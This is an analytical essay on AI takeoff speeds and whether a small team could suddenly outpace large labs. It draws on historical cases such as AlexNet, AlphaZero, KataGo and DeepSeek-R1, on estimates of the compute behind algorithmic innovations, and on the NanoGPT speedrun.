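Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes a debate the two had about this question at the end of 2021. Christiano argued that when people can build something impressive, they could usually have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and somebody does because that version is still useful. In a field with a lot of money and researchers, many people are looking for small ideas with huge payoffs, and somebody will usually find part of such an idea while its payoff is still modest. Large jumps therefore happen mostly in fields where few people are working on the problem.

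Yudkowsky brought up AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that suddenly played Go far better than earlier programs. Christiano answered that too few people had cared about AI at the time to fill in the steps between. He would expect many fewer such surprises if investors put trillions of dollars into AI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares the situation to a company that keeps improving its products but forgets to set up a sales department, so that when it finally does, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Only a company strangely uninterested in profit could leave such an opening for years, and AI companies do care about profit.

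Yudkowsky replied that some inventions have no slightly worse version. The Wright brothers built the first plane that flew, and they didn't do it by making a failed plane's wings four times as large. The atomic bomb was not an ordinary bomb with more explosive in it, and a year before Bitcoin, nobody had run a currency that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% of its transactions. He expects the first truly transformative AI to depend on a similar "secret sauce", and that spending more on the existing approach wouldn't substitute for it.

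Yudkowsky also argued that gradual underlying progress can produce sudden results. Suppose each splitting atom in a nuclear chain reaction causes an average of 0.999 others to split. After 10,000 rounds, the reaction is about 22,000 times weaker than at the start. If the average is 1.001, it is about 22,000 times stronger, so a tiny improvement in a bomb's design can determine whether it explodes. He thinks an AI that improves itself could behave in the same way. Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks the gap might be a month or even an hour.

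The bomb is a difficult example for both of them. It was a huge jump in a field with heavy government funding, which seems bad for Christiano, but the money arrived very suddenly, and his argument is about fields where people have been trying hard for some time. The bomb was also unusual because physicists could calculate a good design in advance. By contrast, Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out how efficient such an engine could be, and early steam engines wasted nearly all their fuel. Learning algorithms have developed much more like steam engines than like the bomb, mainly through trial and error. If that continues, the first version of the missing program should waste a lot of compute, as Greenblatt expects.

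The answer depends a lot on the field. Language models are as crowded and well funded as any technology has ever been, so it would be surprising if everyone had missed a simple trick that made them a thousand times cheaper. Far fewer people work on the methods Byrnes has in mind, and money for language models does little to fill gaps there. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. Alexander's view was closer to Christiano's, because he saw no specific evidence for the large gap that Yudkowsky's view requires, in which extra progress brings almost no benefit until superintelligence arrives.

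### Ideas that seem obvious in hindsight

Besides wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, Byrnes's examples of valuable inventions that arrived late were the torpedo bat and, less confidently, nuclear chain reactions.

Simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time. People had wheels for thousands of years before a luggage executive patented a wheeled suitcase in 1972, and the upright kind with a long handle came about fifteen years later. The torpedo bat, which has more of its wood where the hitter usually meets the ball, became popular in baseball in 2025, though teams could have used it decades earlier. But luggage didn't have thousands of researchers working on it the way AI does, and neither invention put its first users very far ahead.

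Bitcoin is a much better example. Somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto described it in a nine-page paper in 2008, when the main ingredients had been around for about ten years. A very small team had found something enormously valuable that the banks and software companies had missed. But Bitcoin was still small and hard to use in 2010, and it took about another decade to become a big industry. It also stayed ahead of its many copies largely because people already owned it and trusted it. A learning algorithm wouldn't have that protection, since a copy of it would work just as well.

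Nuclear chain reactions fit less well. Leo Szilard thought of the idea in 1933, but he didn't know of an element that would sustain one. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could split, and within a few months several groups of physicists had found evidence that a chain reaction was possible. So there was little time for the idea to go unnoticed, and turning it into a weapon took one of the largest projects in history.

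Byrnes could have added an example from cryptography. Until the 1970s, almost everyone assumed that two people had to share a secret key before they could send each other private messages. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that lets two strangers agree on a key while an eavesdropper listens to everything they say. It needs only a few lines of arithmetic. Ralph Merkle, a student, had already worked out a cruder method, and mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ had found similar ones in secret. So a very small group can find a short, powerful idea that everyone else has missed, but once the field is ready for it, two or three groups may find it within a few years of each other.

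### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes's other example of an answer that can stay hidden was the Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model.

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It is 17 million lines long, not much shorter than the Chrome browser's code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks it is probably longer than all the Lean code that humans have ever written. There is no ordinary paper. Alpöge's attempt at one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

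The proof is correct. Volunteers checked it within a day for the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate proof checkers accepted it.

Finding the proof took more than a single prompt. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had asked Claude to work on the hypothesis, and Claude found a related result but didn't solve it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge then guided the work from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might fit together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. This took months, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), which cites an article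 in *Quanta Magazine*. By contrast, most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI had released in October came from a single prompt. In the same *Quanta* article, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

Byrnes was right that the answer could stay out of reach for a very long time. But he also used the example to suggest that the answer might be short, and so far it isn't. If Nuccio is right, mathematicians in 1950 couldn't have found this proof by being a little cleverer, because much of what it uses didn't exist. That is closer to Hanson's view that a breakthrough depends on many smaller contributions. The long proof could still contain an elegant one. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists a shortened version dated November 25, five days after the announcement.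 His draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still rests on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright.

One mathematician led the work on the proof, but he worked for the company that makes Claude and probably had much more access to it than an outsider could afford. A small team hoping to find the missing program in the same way might need a similar arrangement, which would involve a large laboratory from the start.

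## Have small teams produced leaps in AI before?

Small AI teams have sometimes had unexpected successes, and people who believe in an undiscovered short program for general intelligence often cite them. The table compares six of the best-known cases. All six methods can be described briefly, so the cases differ mostly in the people, the hardware and what happened afterwards.

| Case | People credited | Main training run | Gain | Until others matched it |
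|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 (naming objects in photos) | 3 | 2 gaming cards, under a week | 3 to 6 years of earlier progress | 1 year |
| Transformer, 2017 (translation) | 8, at Google | 8 chips, 3.5 days | Roughly on trend | About 1 year |
| AlphaZero, 2017 (chess, Go and shogi) | 13, at DeepMind | 5,064 chips, 9 hours for chess | Beat the best chess program without human games | 14 months in chess |
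| KataGo, 2019 (Go) | 1 | At most 28 chips, 19 days | About 50 times less compute than a similar system | The code was free from the start |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 (general language model) | About 200 | 2,048 chips, about 2 months | Perhaps 10 times less compute than its rival | About 6 weeks |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 2025 (puzzles) | 1, at Samsung | 4 chips, a few days | Beat some huge models on one test | It never held the record |

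### Three people and two gaming cards

AlexNet is the best example of a few people embarrassing a whole field. The ImageNet competition asked programs to name the object in a photo, choosing from 1,000 categories, and accepted an answer if the right name was among the program's five guesses. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organizers' account, the best program got 28.2% of the photos wrong in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a team of three from the University of Toronto got 16.4% wrong, while the runner-up got 26.2%. (The team's more famous figure of 15.3% comes from a version that also learned from pictures outside the competition's set.)

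Most of AlexNet's ingredients already existed. It was a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors across an image, and researchers had been using such networks since at least 1990. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes what Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton added. They replaced the usual formula for a neuron's output with max(0, x), which made one test network learn six times faster. During training, they switched off a random half of the neurons in two layers so that the network couldn't rely too much on any one neuron. They also wrote fast code for graphics cards and trained the network for five to six days on two gaming cards with 3 GB of memory each. By a rough estimate, a single modern H200 chip could do the same amount of calculation in under half an hour.

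AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's leap was worth three, four or six years of earlier progress, depending on whether one tracks the error rate, its logarithm or its reciprocal. The error rate had fallen by 2.4 points in the previous year, and AlexNet cut it by another 9.4. That is almost four years of progress in one, about three more than expected, which gives the smallest estimate. All three estimates are below the ten-year threshold in AI Impacts' study of other technologies, and two years of results are weak evidence of a trend.

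The Toronto team's lead was short. In 2013 most entries used deep convolutional networks, and nine teams had error rates below 16.4%, including a consultant working alone. Google bought the Toronto team's new company that year, and in 2014 a Google team won with an error rate of 6.7%. Two people at Oxford came close, at 7.3%, so small groups could still compete two years later, though by then their competitors used the same method.

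AlexNet also depended on a dataset the three could not have made themselves. Another group had paid online workers to label millions of pictures, and AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million of them. The dataset was free to use, so the team didn't need scarce data of its own, but a few years earlier, without this data, the method would have been much less impressive.

### Short methods from large companies

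The Transformer came from a group of eight, but the group worked at Google. Most earlier translation programs read a sentence one word at a time, so chips could not process all the words at once. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, replaced this with a step that connects every word directly to every other:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for each pair of words. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and the network uses these shares to mix the values. The words with the highest scores therefore contribute most to a word's new representation. Three researchers in Montreal had already used attention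 for translation in 2014, but they had combined it with a network that read word by word.

The larger Transformer scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, measured by BLEU, which compares a program's output with human translations. The best earlier score was 26.36, from several models combined. A smaller Transformer scored 27.3 after training for 12 hours on eight chips, with about 1/23 of the compute used for the combined models.

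This result was impressive, but it may not have been a leap. Two earlier Google models in the same comparison scored 24.6 in September 2016 and 26.03 in January 2017, a gain of about 1.4 points in four months. At that rate, the Transformer's further gain of 2.4 points would have taken about seven months, and it took five. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the translation scores alone gave little reason to think that June 2017 was special.

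Others matched it within about a year. In *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018), a team mostly from Facebook trained a large Transformer on slightly different data for 85 minutes on 16 machines and scored 29.3.

The Transformer became important because it worked on almost everything and because its advantage grows with scale. Eight people invented it, and the final training run for the translation model was cheap, though finding the design took many more experiments. Turning it into a general language model took a great deal of money. OpenAI used roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, more than 10,000 times the compute of the larger translation model. Other companies had plenty of time to read the paper before then.

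DeepMind's game programs are a purer test of a simple idea, because the learning method is so easy to write down. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero in 2017. A neural network looks at the board and produces a probability for each move (p) and a prediction of who will win (v). Before each move, a search program plays out many possible continuations, guided by the network, and comes up with better move probabilities (π). The program plays a whole game against itself this way and records the result (z) as +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's weights (θ) to make this number smaller:

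loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The (z − v)² part grows when the network is wrong about the winner. The −π · log p part grows when the network's move probabilities differ from what the search found, and c‖θ‖² discourages very large weights. The improved network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from, and the cycle repeats. DeepMind later published the procedure for AlphaZero, the more general version, as a few hundred lines of pseudocode.

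But AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used more hardware than a small team could realistically have got in 2017. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that took around 1,500 machines playing all the time. If each had four of Google's TPU chips, as the machine did in the program's matches, the total comes to about 6,000 chips. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports similar hardware for AlphaZero, with 5,000 TPUs to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours, but four hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to 2.3 years on one chip.

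DeepMind's progress in Go, measured by its own Elo ratings, didn't speed up with AlphaGo Zero, though people often describe that system as a sudden leap. The October 2015 version of AlphaGo was rated 3,144, and the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol five months later was rated 3,739, a gain of about 120 points a month. AlphaGo Zero, published 19 months after the Lee match, reached 5,185 after 40 days of training, which averages about 76 points a month over those 19 months. It did beat the Lee version by 100 games to 0, and its simpler method removed the need for human games. It also needed only 4 TPUs to play, compared with 48 for the Lee version, and DeepMind (2017) credited the change in algorithm for making the system "much more powerful and efficient".

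The bigger surprise was the original AlphaGo, which in 2015 won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It was also more complicated, with two separate networks and a large collection of human games to learn from. If Go is a guide, the system that causes the surprise may be complicated, and a simpler version may come later, when researchers have learned which parts they can remove.

People usually claim that AlphaZero made a jump in how many games a single system could play well. AI Impacts has not investigated this, but doubts that we could learn much about AI in general from one case, and asks whether anyone had been trying hard to build such a system. Before 2017, most people who wanted a strong chess program wrote one specifically for chess.

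AlphaGo Zero's simplicity also made it easier for others to copy. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) found that attempts to reproduce the original AlphaGo failed, partly because its large collection of expert games was hard to get. AlphaGo Zero didn't need those games. DeepMind didn't release its code, but volunteers rebuilt the method for chess from the published description and donated time on their own computers. Their program, Leela Chess Zero, beat a human grandmaster in April 2018 and won a major computer chess cup in February 2019, 14 months after AlphaZero appeared.

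### Doing the same thing for much less

KataGo is probably the best evidence that one person can find large savings that a rich company missed. David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, trained the Go program on about 27 graphics chips for 19 days, or 1.4 chip-years. It became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of the AlphaZero method, which had used 2,000 chips of the same kind for about two weeks, or 74 chip-years. At $3 per chip-hour, KataGo's training would cost about $37,000 and ELF OpenGo's about $1.9 million.

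In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) tested how much each improvement sped up training by removing them one at a time and measuring how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

| Improvement | Training time without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting who will own each point of the board, and the score | 1.65 times as long |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 |
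| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 |
| Searching deeply on only some moves | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then removing the bad ones from the training data | 1.25 |

These multiply to about 9. Wu suspects the true figure is higher, because several improvements were still becoming more useful when the two-day tests ended. Wu also suspects that some of the remaining difference came from better engineering.

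The improvements make intuitive sense. A game of Go produces only one win or loss, which gives the network little information about where it went wrong. If the network also predicts who ends up with each part of the board, it can learn which parts it misjudged, such as the lower left corner. Searching deeply takes a lot of compute, so Wu did it on about a quarter of the moves and played the rest quickly, which gave the network more finished games to learn from.

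But no single idea on this list is decisive. The biggest saves less than a factor of two, and several came from earlier research on Go or images. The list fits the commenter's suggestion that the brain might use 20 separate innovations better than it fits the idea of one missing program. It's also encouraging for small teams, since one person found or collected all six ideas within little more than a year of AlphaZero. Rémi Coulom, another Go programmer, also reached superhuman strength on limited hardware, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), and he too had the network predict territory.

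The savings might not carry over to other problems. Wu thought that many of his methods would, but *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) treats this as something to test for each game. Finishing more games is valuable in Go, where games are long, but in chess it might be better to use the same compute to search more positions.

Volunteers and developers kept training KataGo after Wu's original run, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that a version from a later run took 6,730 chip-days, about 13 times as much as the original. The newest version at that time had taken at least 15,881, more than half of what ELF used. When a better method reduces the compute needed for training, people who want the strongest program usually use the compute they saved to train further.

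DeepSeek did something similar with general language models, which matter much more than Go. In December 2024 it reported that the final training run of its V3 model had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed $2 an hour. In January 2025 it released R1, which starts from V3 and uses reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Newspapers compared the cost of V3's final run with the billions that American companies were spending, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% in a day. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning stage at $294,000.

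The comparison was misleading, because DeepSeek said in its own report that the $5.576 million left out earlier research and experiments. The final run used 2,048 chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the same generation and had spent more than $1 billion on servers. That estimate could be well off, but if it's even roughly right, the final run used about 4% of the chips, and its cost was a small fraction of what DeepSeek spent. With about 200 people and thousands of chips, DeepSeek was also far bigger than a small team.

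R1 still saved compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts its training at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1, the OpenAI reasoning model DeepSeek was trying to match, took about ten times as much. If compute needs usually fall threefold a year, a tenfold saving equals about two years of progress, and R1 came out only four months after the first version of o1. But the estimate for o1 is speculative, and a company that already knows an approach works can skip many of the failed experiments.

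DeepSeek's efficiency also did not put it ahead for long, if at all. R1 roughly matched o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, and about six weeks later the Chinese company Alibaba released a smaller model, QwQ-32B, with similar scores on some of them. By publishing R1's method and weights, DeepSeek was the first to show everyone how a reasoning model worked, and this probably influenced the industry more than its ranking did.

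### Tiny models that solve puzzles

The small recursive models of 2025 are the cases closest to Byrnes's prediction, at least in size. They tackle ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles made to test reasoning rather than knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one grid of colored squares turning into another. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a startup in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. It had 27 million weights, and the company reported a score of about 40% on the first version of the test after training on roughly 1,000 examples. Large language models with thousands of times more weights had scored lower. The model's design was inspired by the brain, with a slow part for planning and a fast part for details, both of which ran repeatedly before the model gave an answer.

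The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, checked this in August. The model scored 32% on puzzles that the public had not seen, which is still very good for its size. But when the foundation replaced the brain-like design with an ordinary Transformer of about the same size, it did almost as well. The results depended much more on a step that the paper had said little about, in which the model repeatedly tries to improve its last answer.

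Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, then removed most of the complicated parts. Her Tiny Recursive Model, published that October under her name alone, uses one small network with 7 million weights. She reported 45% on the first version of the test and 8% on a harder second version. The foundation measured 40% and about 6% on its hidden puzzles. Training takes a few days on four H100 chips and would cost under $1,000.

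This is an impressive result for one person, and a much simpler method did beat a more elaborate one. But neither model can look at a new puzzle and solve it, as a person would. Both learn a separate label for each puzzle, and their training includes the worked examples from the puzzles on which they will later be tested, which the rules allow. In a later study, researchers gave the tiny model a blank or random label instead of the right one, and its accuracy dropped to zero.

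A preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored higher, about 76%, on the first version of the test in December 2024, though at far greater cost per puzzle. o3 can also write an essay or fix a program, which no 7-million-weight puzzle solver can do. The small models show that a small network can do a surprising amount of reasoning on a narrow problem, but they provide little evidence about whether a somewhat larger one would start to reason about everything.

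### What the successes have in common

AlexNet comes closest to meeting all the conditions for a leap by a small team. The method was short, three people put it together, training was cheap and the data was free, but the team did not keep its lead. No other lead in the table lasted much longer. The longest was AlphaZero's 14 months in chess, and DeepMind had thousands of chips and kept its code private.

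Byrnes could reply that a year is plenty for the kind of AI he has in mind, whereas an image classifier can only classify images. None of the six systems could improve itself or get more chips, so their short leads are weak evidence about what a system that could do those things would achieve in a year. They are better evidence about whether a small team would be alone when it built such a system, because other people start using a method very quickly once it visibly works.

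Small teams did better on narrower tasks. AlexNet, KataGo and the tiny puzzle model each improved one skill, and a person or a few people could pay for the training. The two cases in the table that changed general language models took more computing power. The Transformer changed them only after other, much larger training runs, and DeepSeek needed a company with thousands of chips just to catch up with its competitors. Someone who believes in the missing program would expect this, since nobody has found the general method yet. But it means there is no precedent for a small team leaping ahead in general ability, so predicting such a leap should need more evidence than predicting another AlexNet.

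No new small laboratory is known to have outperformed the leading models on a broad measure in 2026 either. Epoch AI concluded in April that companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference, though a big breakthrough might change that. A small team would usually have far less than a tenth.

These six cases are also a biased sample. People remember AlexNet because it won. The ImageNet competition drew 81 entries from 2010 to 2014, counting each team once for every year it entered, and only one made a jump like that. One in 81 probably still overstates how often such jumps happen, since the competition is famous largely because of AlexNet. Thousands of small groups published new learning methods in the same period, and most of those methods never beat anything important. Estimating how often a small team's clever idea transforms a field would require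 counting all of them, and nobody has a good list.

The historical record is also biased against small groups, because they often supply part of a leap that someone else gets credit for. Three people in Montreal developed attention for machine translation three years before Google's 2017 transformer paper, and a few people at Toronto invented dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Large companies used both ideas, but neither let its inventors overtake a large company.

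## How much computing power does it take to find a better method?

Researchers usually go through many failed training runs before one succeeds, and a small team has to pay for the failures too. If Byrnes is right that training a brain-like system would cost about $10,000, a team could try a hundred versions for $1 million. But if the early versions are a thousand times less efficient, each attempt would cost $10 million, and a small team could afford few, if any.

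Nobody can measure how much computing power it would take to find a method that nobody has found. The closest evidence is how much it took to find the methods that today's language models use.

### The experiments behind 36 innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and in Meta's Llama 3 (2024). Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether legal limits on compute would slow research. He looked only at pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model the researchers trained for the paper that introduced it, including models meant only to test one part of the design. Where he could, he also estimated how fast their hardware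 was.

The table shows seven of the 36. The last column, added for this report, converts Barnett's figures to today's rental cost for H100 chips, assuming $3 an hour and 40% of top speed.

| Innovation | What it does | Compute for the paper's experiments | Hardware, in H100s | Cost today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2015 | Splits rare words into common pieces | 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.02 | $20 |
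| Transformer, 2017 | Connects every word directly to every other | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.08 | $80 |
| ZeRO, 2019 | Divides a large model's memory needs among many chips | Negligible | 50 | Very little |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Computes attention with less movement of data inside the chip | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.5 | $1,300 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, 2022 | Finds the best balance between model size and data | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | Unknown | $220,000 |
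| Multi-head latent attention, 2024 | Cuts the memory that attention needs | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP | Unknown | $325,000 |
| Multi-token prediction, 2024 | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Unknown | $800,000 |

The Transformer suggests that a small team could find a better method without much computing power. Its inventors ran all the experiments in their paper on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, and a single H100 could now repeat them in a little over a day.

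About half of the 36 innovations took no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about $4,000 at today's prices. About half needed hardware no faster than eight H100s. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow research dramatically.

A quarter of the innovations (9 of 36) took almost no compute to develop. Most of these do the same calculation more efficiently, so the researchers didn't have to train a model to find out whether it would be as good. But they did need a lot of chips, because the purpose was usually to spread training across a large cluster. For three of the nine, the researchers used hardware equal to between 80 and 480 H100s. A team with 300 H100s could have developed only one of those three, though it would also have had less use for the other two.

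The compute behind an innovation grew about 2.5 times a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1 times a year (1.4 to 2.8). These figures exclude the nine innovations that took almost no compute. Performance per dollar grew only about 1.3 times a year, so spending on a typical innovation roughly doubled annually. If the trends continue, Barnett projects that the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. That would cost about $2 million to rent, and it is more hardware than a small team has. The compute would still be 10 to 100 times less than companies used to train frontier models in 2025.

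The finding that half of the innovations took little compute depends heavily on the older ones. All eight from 2024 exceeded GPT-2's compute, seven of them by more than 30 times. The median for that year was about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or $250,000. A team with 300 H100s could do that much computation in about 12 days, so a small team could still develop the newer innovations, but it couldn't make many mistakes.

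It's less clear whether newer ideas need more compute. In Barnett's data, researchers with faster hardware also used more total compute, and someone at a company with 100,000 chips has little reason to limit their use. Barnett points out that researchers used at least as much compute as his totals show, but may have needed less. In August 2024, for example, DeepSeek's researchers published a better way to share work among the parts of a model, after experiments that took less than 3% of that year's median.

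### What the totals leave out

Barnett's totals cover only the experiments that researchers published, so they leave out most of the failures. If a team tries ten ideas for each one that works, and each costs the same to test, the median innovation of 2024 would cost $2.5 million to find instead of $250,000. Nobody knows the real ratio, and Barnett suggests asking researchers.

The totals also leave out the earlier work that each paper built on. For example, the Transformer's 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't include the experiments in Montreal that produced attention. A small team can use other people's published results without repeating that work. But if the missing program requires several advances that nobody has made yet, the team would need enough computing power to make all of them.

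The most serious omission is probably testing at full scale. An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and many of the original papers included only small tests. The 36 innovations are the ones that Meta and DeepSeek chose for large models, after there was enough evidence to trust them. A team that has just found an idea using little computing power doesn't know whether it will be chosen too.

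The hardware estimates are also less reliable than the compute estimates. Barnett found hardware figures for 23 of the 36 innovations, and the missing ones include nine of the eleven that took the most compute. The true share that needed no more than eight H100s is therefore probably lower than half. He also couldn't count innovations that closed laboratories keep secret, or anything developed for the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning.

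Universities produced only 7 of the 36 innovations, although these included byte-pair encoding and FlashAttention. Companies produced the rest. The split partly reflects which papers Meta and DeepSeek chose to cite. Five of the 17 innovations that Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3 were DeepSeek's own.

Most of the 36 improved a kind of system that already worked, while Byrnes expects a new kind of learning. The Transformer is closer to that than the compute-intensive refinements of 2024 are, so finding the missing program might take little computing power even if improving language models takes a lot. But this assumes that the new method would show promise in small experiments, as the Transformer did in translation.

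### A contest to train a small model quickly

The NanoGPT speedrun shows more clearly how much computing power it takes to improve a learning method on cheap hardware, because anyone can see every step. In this contest, which began in May 2024, people compete to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, in the least time. They train on eight H100s until the model's loss on web text it hasn't seen falls to 3.28. Each new record builds on the code of the one before.

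The first record took 45 minutes, which would cost about $18 in chip rental. By March 2026 the record was 1.43 minutes, or about 57 cents. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors over that period and, with an AI model's help, sorted them by where the ideas came from. Ideas that people took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Ideas they adapted from earlier work made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented for the contest another 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these factors roughly equal the full 31-fold improvement.

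Most of the gain came from catching up with published research. The contestants started from code written to be easy to read, and the first 20 records mainly added techniques that larger laboratories already used. Only one of those 20 introduced a new technique, compared with a third of the later records.

The later records also saved less time and needed more code. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025, each of which saved between half a second and four seconds on a run of two to three minutes. In percentage terms, though, the gains held steady. In a second analysis, published in July 2026, METR found that the record time had fallen by 57% since January 2025 through many small improvements, none larger than 8%.

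The amount of code is a poor guide to how hard an improvement was to find. One contributor told METR that a one-line change had made training 1.3% faster after about five hours of work. Another small code change, which gave a 2.0% speedup, took about 40 hours of reading and experiments. For a third improvement, a 3.1% speedup, the contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days, and one of them worked. This suggests that there could be many failures missing from Barnett's totals, though most of those 30 ideas probably took little computing power to reject.

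METR estimated that the people behind all 82 records up to April 2026 spent about 1,650 hours on them, less than a year of full-time work for one person. At $150 an hour, that is about $250,000. Since early 2025, each 1% improvement has taken roughly 16 hours. These estimates are based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses from the code, and they leave out a lot of background thinking. One of the two contributors estimated this thinking at about 500 hours over the year.

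Compute cost much less than labor. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and said that contestants mostly experimented on a single chip before a final test on eight. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

The contest has also produced at least one idea that matters for large models. Its third record introduced Muon, a new optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Muon evens out each update so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. The Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu later used it to train their large language models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. So people with a few chips can make a discovery that the largest developers want. But Muon didn't put its inventor ahead of those companies, which had the compute to use it on a much larger scale.

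The biggest surprise came on October 28, 2026, when Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, reported cutting the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. The method uses n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens, to retrieve hints for the model, so the model has less to learn for itself. It made training almost six times faster, while all the earlier records since the start of 2025 had together made it 5.4 times faster, from 214.2 seconds to 39.9.

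By AI Impacts' measure, this jump equaled nearly two years of progress at the average rate since January 2025, but only about one year at the more recent rate, since the record had already halved between June and October. One person made the jump, in a crowded contest where no gain between January 2025 and April 2026 had exceeded 8%. A full training run with the new method costs about four cents.

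This is good evidence that a simple idea can stay hidden where many people are looking for small gains, but weaker evidence about powerful AI. A tiny model that trains for seconds hasn't had time to learn which words commonly follow which, so hints of this kind should help it a great deal. A large model learns most of these patterns anyway, so the trick might help it very little. Some other improvements help more as the model grows.

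### AI agents as researchers

If ideas and labor are the bottleneck, a small team could gain a lot from AI agents, which are language models that work on a task by themselves, for example by writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. By April 2026, four of the contest's records listed an AI agent alongside a human contributor. METR judged all four improvements fairly shallow, although one agent found a bug that people had overlooked for months.

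METR then gave six models the record from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days, with up to 32 H100s. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, mistook random variation for progress and improved nothing. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. METR estimates that each 1% takes $2,500 of human labor, so the same gains would have cost about $3,750 and $2,500 if people had made them. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas but described most of them as "fiddling with knobs".

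Experiments made up roughly 70% to 90% of the agents' costs in most runs, while the two human contributors had spent far more on their own time than on chips. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, so the gap should shrink. But an agent can produce hundreds of variations in a day, and these need testing, so compute is more of a bottleneck for agents than it was for people working in their spare time.

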